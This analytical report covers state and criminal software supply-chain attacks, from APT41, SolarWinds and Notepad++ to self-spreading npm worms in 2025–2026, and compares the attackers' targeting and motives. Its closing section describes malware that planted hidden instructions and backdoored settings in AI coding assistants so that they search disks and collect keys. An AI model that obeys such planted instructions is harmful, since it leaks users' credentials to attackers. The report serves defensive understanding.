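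Kaspersky searched for similar malware and found three more affected vendors in Asia, including game companies in Thailand and South Korea. In these vendors' software, the malicious code seemed to be part of the program from the start. Kaspersky also found a doctored version of a standard Microsoft software-building tool that added the code whenever a developer built a particular game.

### How strong the links are

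| Supplier | Mandiant's judgement | Other judgements |
|---|---|---|
| NetSarang, 2017 | Confirmed APT41 | Microsoft: BARIUM |
| CCleaner, 2017 | Unconfirmed | Avast: probably a Chinese group called Axiom; Hsieh and Chen: "allegedly" BARIUM |
| ASUS, 2018 | First stage unconfirmed, reported second stage confirmed | Kaspersky: probably related to BARIUM |
| Game companies, 2018 | Confirmed APT41 | Kaspersky: very similar to the ASUS case |

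According to The Hacker News (2019), Microsoft attributed the NetSarang attack to BARIUM, its name for a group that overlaps with APT41. This is the best supported of the first three attributions. Mandiant found that the malware in the NetSarang attack shared code with a backdoor that APT41 had used at an American game studio in May 2016, and that the two operations' servers overlapped with others the group had used.

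The evidence that APT41 carried out the CCleaner attack is mixed. Mandiant found no code shared between the malware sent to CCleaner's customers and the malware from the other supplier attacks, and other Chinese groups had also used one of the tools involved. But that comparison doesn't cover the copy of ShadowPad on Piriform's own computers. Few groups seem to have had ShadowPad in April 2017, so its presence there makes APT41 or a close associate more likely to be responsible. Kaspersky also reported that in 2018 ShadowPad's operators used a server in a South Korean university's network that Avast had already linked to the CCleaner intruders.

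Mandiant and Kaspersky differ over where the ShadowPad copy in the ASUS case came from. Mandiant describes it as the second stage installed by the tampered update, but says it couldn't confirm this sequence of events. Kaspersky, which found the file, says the attackers had placed it on the internal network of one of the companies whose software they abused. If Kaspersky is right, the file links APT41 to a break-in at a supplier in this wave of attacks, but is weaker evidence of who received the ASUS update.

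The list of supplier attacks is shorter after 2018, and the links are weaker. Mandiant's list ends in 2018 because the report dates from 2019. ENISA's 2021 study adds the intrusion at SITA, whose entry point was unknown. Google Cloud later wrote that the group has "frequently used software supply chain compromises", but gave no dates. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* attributes a later hijack of updates to the text editor Notepad++ to a different Chinese group, Lotus Blossom.

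### Direct break-ins by APT41 and by ShadowPad's users

Between 20 January and 11 March 2020, FireEye saw APT41 try to exploit flaws in Citrix, Cisco and Zoho products at more than 75 FireEye customers. HSToday's *Chinese Threat Actor APT41 Initiates Global Intrusion Campaign Using Multiple Exploits* (2020) lists targets in 20 countries and in industries from banking to oil. FireEye couldn't tell whether the group had scanned the whole internet or picked its targets, but thought the second more likely.

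The figure of 75 refers to attempts. Exploiting the Citrix flaw seems to have worked at just one of the targeted organisations, according to Dark Reading's *China-Based Threat Group Launches Widespread Malicious Campaign*. Duo (2020) notes that the flaw had been public since 17 December 2019 and that the attacks started about ten days after somebody released code showing how to exploit it. The Zoho flaw became public only in March 2020. Darktrace, a security company whose customers were among the victims, saw little or no activity after the Zoho break-ins and thought that the group was collecting access to as many organisations as it could.

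American prosecutors have alleged that one team used both supply-chain compromise and direct exploitation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* (2020) describes charges against three men at a Chinese company, Chengdu 404, over intrusions at more than 100 organisations. The men allegedly compromised software providers and altered their code to reach the providers' customers. They also allegedly used publicly available exploits, including those for the Citrix and Zoho flaws. Rosen said in *Remarks by Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey A. Rosen* that the supplier attacks "turbo-charged" the hacking. No court has tested these allegations, as the men remained in China.

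The charges also make it less clear that one attacker was choosing between supply-chain compromise and direct exploitation. Hsieh and Chen divide APT41 into two subgroups. They attribute the NetSarang and ASUS compromises to two men in one subgroup, whom prosecutors charged separately from the men in the other, Chengdu 404. If they are right, the best-documented supplier attacks and the exploitation of 2020 may have been the work of different people with shared tools and a shared past. The charges against the Chengdu 404 men would still show a single team using both routes, but the Justice Department's announcement doesn't name the suppliers they compromised.

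APT41 kept exploiting vulnerabilities after 2020. *Does This Look Infected?* (Brown, Ta and colleagues, 2022) describes a months-long campaign against American state governments that began in May 2021. Trend Micro's *APT41 Resurfaces as Earth Baku With New Cyberespionage Campaign* covers another, dating back to July 2020, in which the group chose its entry method to suit each victim's systems. *APT41 Cyber-Espionage Campaign Targets U.S. Policy Institutions*, a summary by the security vendor Hive Pro, reports that in April 2025 the group attacked an American non-profit that works on government policy, using flaws that had been public for years, such as Log4j and a 2017 flaw in a web framework.

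ShadowPad's other users have also attacked organisations directly. The backdoor appeared in the March 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers, according to Global Security Mag's *SentinelLabs releases in-depth study on ShadowPad malware*. Trend Micro later found that intruders with ShadowPad and similar tools had targeted at least 21 companies in 15 countries. They got in by exploiting weak passwords and bypassing multi-factor authentication, so these cases aren't evidence of software exploitation. Some victims were also hit with ransomware, which is unusual for a tool associated with spies.

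SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke* describes ShadowPad and related intrusions between June 2024 and March 2025. The victims included a South Asian government body, a European media organisation, and an IT services and logistics company. Red Sky Alliance's *CN Threat Actors Hammer at Top Tier Targets*, a repost of the same research, explains that the IT services and logistics company had managed hardware for SentinelOne's employees. An intruder there might have been able to reach SentinelOne, but the choice of victim alone doesn't show that this was the aim.

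### What separates the occasions

Mandiant judges that compromising a supplier takes more effort than the usual ways of attacking many targets, such as large phishing campaigns, but it also explains why APT41 might accept the extra work. Investigators can identify a phishing campaign's targets from the emails' recipients, but they can learn almost nothing about the intended targets from 2.27 million CCleaner downloads until somebody recovers the attackers' records. An update also reaches individual employees' laptops, which the exploits of 2020 could not attack directly because they worked against internet-facing equipment.

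Only the ASUS case looks like attackers choosing a route to a fixed target. The tampered updates carried the addresses of the machines they wanted, though nobody knows whether they had tried to reach those machines another way. In the CCleaner case, the attackers started with at least some companies in mind but chose others from whatever machines turned up. The 2020 campaign depended even more on opportunity, since it began soon after other people had published a working method.

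APT41's skills probably made compromising suppliers easier for it than for most groups. Since at least 2012 it had broken into the systems game companies use to develop and run their products, at first largely to make money. It had also used at least 19 signing certificates stolen from game studios. Mandiant regards the later supplier attacks as a natural extension of this work. An attacker needs little of this experience to run a published exploit against an unpatched Citrix device.

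One piece of evidence links a direct attack and a supplier compromise, within months of each other, to the same operator or to colleagues sharing an account. In June 2018, somebody posing as an employee of the game company Valve sent phishing emails to a cryptocurrency exchange. An account with the same name and email address had created the online document from which the ShadowPad copy in the ASUS case took its instructions. Phishing isn't vulnerability exploitation, but it is a direct attack on the target, and it may have been enough for a single company whose staff had known email addresses.

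The choice between supply-chain compromise and direct exploitation may also depend on who ordered the work. Mandiant thinks, with moderate confidence, that APT41's members are contractors for the Chinese state, and it attributes changes in their spying targets to new assignments. The same team would need different methods for a client who wants a few hundred particular computers than for one who wants access to many companies.

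Direct exploitation has since become a better substitute for the CCleaner compromise, which gave its attackers a large pool of victims to choose from. Recorded Future (2025), writing about a different Chinese group, finds that several state-sponsored groups now exploit internet-facing devices to get a foothold in many organisations before choosing which to pursue. APT41's 2020 campaign looks like an early attempt at this. If APT41 can now choose its victims from many compromised devices, it has less reason to spend five months inside a supplier's network.

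## State operations that infected thousands to reach a few

The attackers behind the CCleaner and ASUS operations infected hundreds of thousands of computers but targeted a few hundred at most. Russian and North Korean groups have done something similar through suppliers with tens or hundreds of thousands of customers.

In these operations, attackers usually start by compromising the systems a supplier uses to build or distribute its software. A routine update then carries the first-stage code to customers, where it contacts the attackers' server and often sends details about the computer it is on. The attackers use those details to choose which machines get the second stage.

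An attacker's decision to enter only a few of the networks it has infected is better evidence of its preferences than its decision to use the supply chain. Outsiders rarely know what other ways in the attacker had. But once the first stage is running in thousands of networks, the attacker can plainly enter many more of them with little extra technical work, so it is choosing to leave most of them alone.

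### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2021

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the intruders had stolen credentials and were inside the company's systems by January 2019 at the latest. They read staff email and copied files that probably contained source code. SolarWinds never established how they got in, though it ruled out a known flaw it had failed to patch. One method it still considered likely was a zero-day in another firm's product, which would mean that this supply-chain compromise began with direct exploitation.

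In October 2019 the intruders added harmless code to Orion to check that it would reach the finished product. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company FireEye, told senators about this test in February 2021 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2022). The intruders had altered the process that turns source code into a finished program, not the source code itself, so a programmer rereading the code would have found nothing wrong.

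The Orion versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020 contained the backdoor that investigators named SUNBURST. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* explains that SUNBURST waited 12 days before doing anything and shut down if it found certain monitoring or research tools on the machine.

Nobody publicly identified the backdoor until December. FireEye, a second-stage victim, had noticed something odd in its network in November and put almost 100 people on the investigation. SolarWinds acknowledged the compromise on 13 December. The next day it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 18,000 of its roughly 33,000 Orion customers might have received the malicious code, Krebs on Security (2020) reported.

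Four American agencies gave the first official account of the follow-up on 5 January 2021, in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021). They called the attacker "likely Russian in origin" and the operation an effort to gather intelligence. They said a "much smaller number" of the roughly 18,000 affected customers had seen further activity on their systems, including fewer than ten government agencies. MeriTalk quotes Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, as saying on 17 February that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies. Fox (2021) reported the same numbers for the Associated Press in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*.

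SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. It based this on a sample of internet address lookups, which showed that very few infected servers had gone on to communicate with the attackers. The White House total is slightly higher, perhaps because it includes organisations that the same group entered by other means. Senator Mark Warner told the hearing that investigators had found victims who did not use SolarWinds software.

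Warner pointed out that the attackers could have done far more damage to thousands of companies. His Republican counterpart, Marco Rubio, agreed that such an operation could have caused chaos, but said that everything known so far indicated espionage.

### 3CX, 2022 to 2023

3CX makes internet telephone software and, according to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, has more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users. In March 2023, its desktop application was found to contain malware, and Mandiant traced the break-in to a second supplier.

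That supplier was Trading Technologies, which had made X_Trader, a program for financial traders. It discontinued the program in 2020, but a copy was still on its website in 2022, according to Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023). Hackers whom Google's researchers linked to the North Korean government compromised the website in February 2022. In April a 3CX employee installed a tampered copy of X_Trader, and the intruders had access to 3CX's network for nearly a year, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. They eventually reached the systems 3CX used to build its Windows and Mac applications.

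The 3CX compromise was the first case Mandiant had seen of one software supply-chain attack leading to another. Mandiant links the intruders, with moderate confidence, to a financially motivated North Korean operation, according to Digital Watch's *3CX software supply chain attack was caused by another supply chain attack*.

The attackers followed up on very few of 3CX's customers. Axios cites Kaspersky's finding that they targeted only a handful of cryptocurrency firms, and MITRE also lists victims in the defence industry. The attackers may have reached 3CX partly by luck. A trading program is good bait for thieves looking for financial firms, but a telephone software company is not an obvious user of one, so the intruders may simply have noticed that one of their victims was itself a supplier.

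### Notepad++, 2025 to 2026

Notepad++ is a free text editor that many programmers use. In February 2026 its developers disclosed that attackers had hijacked its updates in 2025. The lead developer, Don Ho, said the hijacking began in June, according to ITPro's *Notepad++ hackers remained undetected and pushed malicious updates for six months*.

The attackers broke into a server at Hostinger, which hosted the Notepad++ website, and searched it for that one site. They did not alter the editor's code. Hostinger believes that routine maintenance shut them out of the server on 2 September, but they kept the credentials for an internal service until 2 December and could have used them to keep redirecting update requests to their own servers. BeyondMachines' *Notepad++ users targeted in supply chain attack through update mechanism* explains that the editor's updater did not properly check what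 it downloaded.

The attackers behind the Notepad++ compromise redirected only the users they had chosen, while everyone else kept receiving genuine updates. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) identifies about a dozen targeted machines between July and October 2025. They belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT service provider in Vietnam, and individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia. This count is a minimum because Kaspersky mainly sees its own customers' computers. BeyondMachines reports at least three victim organisations with interests in East Asia. Miller (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, reports that the research team Unit 42 later found targets across a much wider area.

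Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also attributes the operation to Lotus Blossom, with moderate confidence. Windows Report's *Notepad++ Updates Hijacked in State-Sponsored Attack, Developers Respond* reports a competing attribution to APT31, the group that probably carried out Kingslayer.

### How selective they were

The table works out each operation's selectivity from the best available figures.

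| Operation | First stage | Second stage | Selectivity | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | 1,646,536 PCs | 40 PCs | 40 ÷ 1,646,536 = 0.0024% | The attackers' records have a gap of about 40 hours |
| ShadowHammer, 2018 | 500,000 to 1,000,000 computers | Up to about 600 | 600 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.06%, to 600 ÷ 500,000 = 0.12% | The 600 are addresses on a target list, not confirmed infections |
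| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | About 109 organisations | 109 ÷ 18,000 = 0.6% | The 18,000 are downloads, and some of the 109 may have been entered another way |
| 3CX, 2023 | Unknown, at most 600,000 customers | A handful | Cannot be calculated | Nobody has published a count of infected customers |
| Notepad++, 2025 | About 12 machines | About 12 machines | 12 ÷ 12 = 100% | Both counts are minimums |

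The figure of 18,000 SolarWinds customers overstates how many the attackers could reach through the backdoor, because some never installed the update they had downloaded and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. If a third of the 18,000 fell into those two groups, selectivity would be 109 ÷ 12,000, or 0.9%. Other plausible assumptions are unlikely to raise it much above a few per cent.

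The CCleaner attack appears 250 times as selective as the SolarWinds attack, and much of that gap comes from who used the software. Orion's customers were organisations large enough to need network monitoring, while CCleaner's were mostly individuals cleaning up a PC. If 1% of the infected CCleaner machines were in companies, the attackers chose 40 out of about 16,500 such machines, or 0.24%. In addition, the CCleaner row counts computers, while the SolarWinds row counts organisations, each of which may have had many compromised computers.

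The share of infected 3CX customers that the attackers went on to target depends almost entirely on how many were infected, and that number is missing. Five victims would be 0.0008% of 600,000 customers but 0.1% of 5,000. Early comparisons with SolarWinds used the customer total, but Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* noted at the time that nobody yet knew how far the campaign had spread.

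The Notepad++ operation scores 100% because the attackers chose their targets before sending anything. The definition therefore makes it the least selective operation in the table, although it affected the fewest uninvolved people. A fairer denominator would be the number of users whose updates the attackers could have redirected, but that number is unknown.

### Why leave most of the victims alone

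The most common explanation for why attackers pursue so few of the victims they infect is that each additional one raises the chance of discovery. One alert victim can end a supplier compromise, because the supplier then withdraws the software everywhere. If each second-stage victim has an independent 1% chance of noticing the intruder, the chance that at least one notices is 33% with 40 victims (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000.

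SolarWinds fits this explanation well. The first stage sat in thousands of networks for about nine months before a company that had received the second stage discovered it. Rubio told the hearing that the attackers had used separate infrastructure and methods for each victim, so evidence from one network would have done little to help find the others. The Notepad++ attackers changed their malware about once a month, which was extra work with little purpose except to avoid detection. Kaspersky and Rapid7 both interpret the selective delivery as a way to stay hidden, though they are inferring the motive from the attackers' behaviour.

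However, the SolarWinds attackers also went after FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins and had responded to more than 1,000 of them in 2020. A group whose main concern was avoiding discovery would have left it out, so the SolarWinds attackers must have thought that what FireEye held was worth the risk. FireEye did discover them, which ended the operation.

A shortage of people could also explain the small numbers, because somebody has to work through each victim's network. If one operator could handle five networks at a time, 109 victims would need about 22 operators and 18,000 would need 3,600. This explanation is plausible for SolarWinds, where the attackers prepared separately for each victim, but a cautious attacker with plenty of staff would have done the same. The Notepad++ case is evidence against it, because a team that could rebuild its malware every month could presumably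 have handled more than a dozen machines in four months. Nobody has properly tested the explanation, since the public evidence doesn't include staffing levels for any of these groups. Its distinctive prediction is that the same group would take on more victims if it had more operators.

The third explanation is that the attackers only ever wanted a few of the recipients. ShadowHammer is the clearest case, because the list of target machines was in the code before any customer installed it. A staff shortage might have kept such a list short, but it wouldn't explain why the attackers knew the individual machines in advance. Some victims of the SolarWinds attackers didn't use SolarWinds software, which also suggests that the group had particular organisations in mind and reached some through Orion and others by different means.

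Attackers can have reasons other than narrow intelligence orders for wanting only a few recipients. The 3CX intruders were probably after money, and few businesses that use internet telephones keep cryptocurrency that a thief can take. The Notepad++ victims fit Lotus Blossom's long interest in South-East Asian governments and its more recent interest in Latin America, but nobody has publicly identified the individuals among them. Some of the SolarWinds victims were large IT vendors, which the attackers may have wanted mainly to reach other organisations.

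All of these explanations may apply to the same attacker. The evidence is strongest for narrow aims, because ShadowHammer's target list shows them directly. Fear of discovery better explains how the attackers behaved after choosing their victims.

### NotPetya, the opposite case

In June 2017 the Russian group Sandworm put destructive code into an update of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. The code made infected computers unusable and spread by itself, using exploits stolen from American intelligence, according to the Atlantic Council. The attack had no second stage for chosen victims. It disrupted the shipping company Maersk, the delivery company FedEx and the drug maker Merck.

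Sandworm's only targeting decision was its choice of supplier. Companies that file Ukrainian taxes are mostly in Ukraine, so a malicious update without a worm would have done most of its damage there. But multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks, and the worm spread abroad through those connections.

The explanations for selectivity mostly predict NotPetya's lack of it. An attacker who wipes a computer gives up any hope of staying hidden there and has no stolen files to read. Ukraine is also a much broader target than a list of 600 machines. These explanations don't settle whether Sandworm expected the damage abroad or cared about it. NotPetya does show that a supplier compromise is selective only if the attacker makes it so.

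### What direct exploitation could have offered

The SolarWinds attackers clearly had direct routes available, because they used some. Mandia described a campaign lasting decades, in which the Orion backdoor was just what the group happened to build in 2020. Orion gave them trusted code on servers in thousands of organisations at once and let them decide later which ones mattered.

Separate break-ins would have been harder to undo. When FireEye found the backdoor, defenders everywhere learned what to look for, and within days Microsoft controlled a domain that the attackers used to run infected systems. If the group had entered 100 organisations through 100 unrelated weaknesses, finding one intrusion would have revealed little about the other 99. Separate break-ins lose this advantage when the attacker uses the same exploit everywhere, as in most mass exploitation campaigns, because publishing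 one fix alerts every target.

Phishing was an obvious alternative for the Notepad++ attackers. DomainTools' *Fourteen Newsletters and Fifteen Winters* reports that Lotus Blossom relied heavily on targeted emails in earlier campaigns. Such emails would normally be enough to reach a dozen victims. Exploiting internet-facing systems would have worked against some of the organisations but probably not against the individuals, since home computers don't usually accept incoming connections from the internet.

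Risky Business' *Risky Bulletin* reported that at least two other Chinese groups began directly exploiting a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. One of them, Earth Lamia, has targeted organisations in Latin America and South-East Asia, where most of the known Notepad++ victims were. The flaw became public only after the malicious Notepad++ updates had stopped, so it wasn't an option for that operation.

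The ASUS attackers may have had no direct route to their targets. They had a list of MAC addresses, which don't show where to find a computer on the internet, so they couldn't have scanned for those machines. Instead, the tampered update checked the MAC address of every machine it reached.

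## Criminal package compromises and self-spreading npm worms since 2025

Most of the criminals who have attacked npm since 2025 wanted passwords and access keys for code repositories, cloud accounts and package registries, which nearly every developer's machine holds. Some of them used worms to automate the collection. The ASUS attackers, by contrast, targeted only a few hundred particular computers.

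### How a worm spreads through a registry

A registry worm begins with one infected package. When a developer installs it, npm can immediately run code from the package. The code searches the machine for credentials. If it finds a key for publishing the developer's packages, it releases new versions of the developer's other packages with a copy of itself inside. Whoever installs those versions may infect their own packages, so the attacker has to infect only the first one. Many of the infected machines are build servers, which install packages automatically whenever a project's code changes and often hold publishing keys.

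Suppose developers install one publisher's infected packages d times an hour, the registry removes them after t hours, and a share p of the installing machines hold a publishing key the worm hasn't already used. Each infected publisher infects an average of R = d × t × p others. With 600 installations an hour, a two-hour delay and one machine in a thousand holding a key, R is 1.2 and the worm keeps growing. If the registry takes one hour, R is 0.6 and the worm dies out. A worm's spread depends heavily on which package it infects first and how quickly the registry removes infected packages.

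### From Nx to SANDWORM_MODE

Shortly before the worms appeared, attackers compromised Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. They stole the project's publishing key through a flaw in its automated workflow and released malicious versions on 26 August 2025. The malware copied developers' keys and posted them in public repositories on the victims' own GitHub accounts, but it didn't spread by itself. The attackers then used some of the keys to make thousands of private repositories public.

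The first worm, Shai-Hulud, appeared in mid-September, and the American agency CISA counted more than 500 infected packages. A second version in late November infected nearly 800 and posted stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories. The security company Wiz traced the first 25,000 or so repositories to about 350 accounts, so the number of repositories is not a count of victims.

Another campaign that month, IndonesianFoods, put about 44,000 packages on npm, most of them spam that published more spam packages. It involved far more packages than Shai-Hulud but did far less harm.

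In February 2026 the security company Socket found SANDWORM_MODE, a worm with only 19 packages. The attackers had uploaded these themselves, under names resembling those of popular tools, whereas most of the hundreds of packages in Shai-Hulud belonged to other people and had been taken over by the worm. The count of 19 therefore doesn't show how many developers installed the malicious packages.

### TeamPCP and the release of the worm's code

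TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780, emerged in late 2025. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes a Google analyst who describes it as a community of skilled individuals around one central figure, with no single operator.

TeamPCP's best-documented campaign began with Trivy, a program that companies use to check their software for vulnerabilities. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group stole a key through a misconfigured workflow in late February. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March the group released a malicious version through every distribution channel at once, and the malware reached thousands of automated build systems.

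The group also compromised LiteLLM, which connects programs to more than 100 AI models, and tools from the security company Checkmarx. Checkmarx was compromised again in May, which McCarthy (2026), in *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack*, attributes to credentials that the company never fully revoked after March.

From late April, TeamPCP also used a worm known as mini Shai-Hulud. Snyk (2026) found it in four packages for SAP's business software on 29 April. In May it reached packages from TanStack, UiPath and the AI company Mistral. Later that month the attackers published 639 malicious versions of packages in the @antv family of charting tools within one hour, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. These versions belonged to about 323 packages, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a record that Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy keeps on ramimac.me.

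The shared name has confused attribution. Krebs attributes Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP, but in McCarthy's record the original worm was separate from TeamPCP, which later borrowed its name.

In May, people claiming to belong to TeamPCP published the worm's source code and invited other criminals to adapt it. ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* reports that the original soon disappeared from GitHub, but that researchers believe several copies survived. TeamPCP then offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever carried out the largest supply-chain attack with the code, measured by downloads of the compromised packages, and offered to buy any useful access entrants gained. Investigators who find the worm's code in a later attack can therefore no longer infer much about who launched it.

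Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August. Police said in a statement that the malicious code had "potentially compromised" more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. According to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), the commander later told reporters that the group had compromised "at least a thousand", omitting "potentially". The courts have yet to test the charges.

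### Axios

Axios, a library that programs use to fetch data from the web, has around 100 million downloads a week. At the end of March 2026, while TeamPCP was exploiting the access it had gained through Trivy, an attacker used a stolen npm key to publish two malicious versions of Axios. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that mostly steals money, partly because the malware resembled the group's earlier tools. Microsoft also blamed North Korea, but uses a different name for the group.

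The Axios attackers published the two versions by hand, without a worm. Their probable motive matches that of the criminal campaigns, but the attack is attributed to North Korea, so any split between "state" and "criminal" package attacks depends on how the analyst classifies North Korean operations.

### ChainDrop, and why its totals disagree

On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a library for storing data, and several related packages. According to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), published by the security company StepSecurity, the attacker first released infected versions of 11 packages through the projects' own release systems, so those versions carried valid signed records of how they had been built. The worm then used credentials from other victims to infect 433 more packages. By Likhith's count, the attack produced 2,212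 malicious versions across 444 packages in under four hours.

Aikido, another security company, published different figures. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that Aikido found at least 868 affected packages and 1,381 affected versions, but its headline gives the number of versions as the number of packages. ITPro gives Aikido's count as 444 packages and 1,381 versions, which may come from an earlier edition of Aikido's page or mix two companies' figures.

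Timing explains only some of the difference, because both companies were counting while the worm was still spreading. If Aikido had simply counted later, it should have found more versions as well as more packages. Instead it found more packages (868 against 444) but fewer versions (1,381 against 2,212), so the companies must also have applied different rules or missed different things. Likhith mentions that the worm republished dozens of old versions of many packages, so a rule about which of these to include could change the version count a great deal.

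The download figures disagree for a simpler reason. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, relays Aikido's total of two billion a month, while Elastic Security Labs puts it at over 1.3 billion. Elastic lists monthly downloads for five packages, which add up to about 1.36 billion:

600 + 580 + 137 + 30 + 16 = 1,363 million

The list omits file-entry-cache, which has 557 million downloads a month. Adding it brings the total to 1.92 billion, so this omission probably accounts for nearly all of the gap.

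Almost all of the two billion monthly downloads come from the 11 packages the attacker infected directly. Their weekly downloads in Likhith's table sum to about 515 million, or 2.2 billion a month. The 433 packages that the worm reached by itself made the package count 40 times larger but added few downloads.

These download counts measure how often people normally install any version of a package over a week or a month, so a download is not necessarily an infection. The infected keyv release was available for about 100 minutes, a period in which keyv would normally be downloaded about 1.5 million times. Most of those downloads would have been of older versions, because projects usually accept automatic updates only within the major version they already use, and the infected release started a new one.

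The best-supported count of victims is much smaller. StepSecurity reports at least 14 compromised organisations, including ServiceTitan, a business software maker that accounted for 141 of the worm's 433 packages. The count covers organisations whose publishing credentials the worm used. Others that only installed an infected version may have lost credentials without anyone outside noticing. Hive Pro's *ChainDrop* names no attacker, and the worm's descent from Shai-Hulud is weak evidence of who was behind it now that the code is public.

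### September to November 2026

Smaller attacks have continued since the arrests. In September, four new npm packages contained exactly the same malicious file as those in the @antv attack in May, although npm had by then begun to scan every new release. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that attackers also compromised packages that month on both npm and PyPI belonging to MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents.

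On 8 October researchers found a worm in the npm package for Tensorlake, a service for running AI agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) dates its detection to about 11 minutes after publication. The package usually gets 12,000 downloads a week, so about 13 people or build servers would have installed some version of it in that time.

Later in October, security companies discovered a worm called testmetest. ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that SafeDep first found 18 packages and thought the operation was confined to accounts the attackers controlled. JFrog then found 25 packages and 42 infected repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, with activity going back to July. The worm had therefore been infecting real projects for three months while the much larger ChainDrop made the news.

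The autumn's largest reported counts come from a campaign that mostly bypassed the package registries. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that, from 10 November, an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials used 4,837 accounts to test for access to 61,764 repositories. Credential-stealing malware ran in more than 1,800 of them, or about 3%. It also got into one PHP package and one Go package, though the Go version could not run during a build.

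On 17 November attackers published two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the package gets 192,534 downloads a month. PyPI removed the first release after 31 minutes and the second after about eight. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates about 150 downloads of the first release, based on the usual hourly rate. Including the second raises the estimate to nearly 190, about a thousandth of the monthly figure.

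| Attack | Packages | Malicious versions | Usual downloads | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWORM_MODE, February | 19 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Axios, March | 1 | 2 | About 100 million a week | No full count |
| @antv, May | About 323 | 639 | Not stated | No full count |
| ChainDrop, August | 444 or 868 | 2,212 or 1,381 | About two billion a month | At least 14 organisations |
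| Tensorlake, October | 1 | 1 | 12,000 a week | None named |
| testmetest, October | 25 | 82, some harmless | Not stated | 11 repository owners |
| Agent Framework, November | 1 | 2 | 192,534 a month | None named |

### What the thieves did with the credentials

TeamPCP checked its stolen keys quickly, since they were useful only while they worked. Wiz's investigation, as summarised in McCarthy's record, found that the attackers tested keys automatically and, within 24 hours, listed what each one could access in the victim's cloud account. They then copied source code, databases and further secrets. In a case that Kudelski Security investigated, the intruders searched a cloud account across all 29 of Amazon's regions. They had the permissions to create a way back in but did not do so.

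TeamPCP also passed access to other criminals, including, according to McCarthy, the extortion groups LAPSUS$ and ShinyHunters and the ransomware operation Vect. It announced its partnership with Vect in March. By the end of that month SANS ISC, a centre that tracks attacks, was reporting that TeamPCP ran two ransomware operations and that data from the drug maker AstraZeneca had been released. The theft and extortion are well documented, but there is less public evidence that anyone used this access to encrypt a particular victim's files. The Australian commander described ransomware only as one thing the group could have done.

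The partnership with ShinyHunters went badly. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Червь Shai-Hulud и выдумки ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a WIRED article, ShinyHunters took the stolen data in April and began demanding ransoms on its own. By then, Google had an undercover analyst in the group's private chat. Google sent hundreds of warnings to cloud providers, which cancelled stolen keys before the criminals could use them for extortion.

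The loss figures therefore measure different stages. CloudSEK, a security company, found that the LiteLLM attack alone had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, over twice the police figure for the whole campaign. Both figures could be right if the police counted only organisations they thought the group might have entered, but the police haven't published their method. Named victims with confirmed consequences are far fewer. They include the European Commission, which lost data from its cloud systems, and GitHub, where the group claimed at least 3,800 repositories after an employee installed an infected add-on.

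Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency company, said that keys exposed by the November Shai-Hulud worm led to the theft of about $8.5 million from its users in December 2025. Few other cases connect a registry worm to a specific financial loss.

### Where AI came in

The Nx malware looked for AI coding assistants that the developer had installed and trusted, and instructed them to search the disk for valuable files. SANDWORM_MODE added a fake tool to victims' assistants that contained hidden instructions to collect keys.

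Later worms used coding assistants to start running. Shah reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud strikes again* that the @antv malware planted backdoors in the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. ChainDrop left similar settings in infected repositories, so a developer could run the malware by opening one in a code editor or with Claude Code, without installing any package.

Attackers have also started stealing access to AI accounts. The July compromise of jscrambler, an npm package for protecting code, took settings files for AI coding tools, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026). The November GitHub campaign took keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot.

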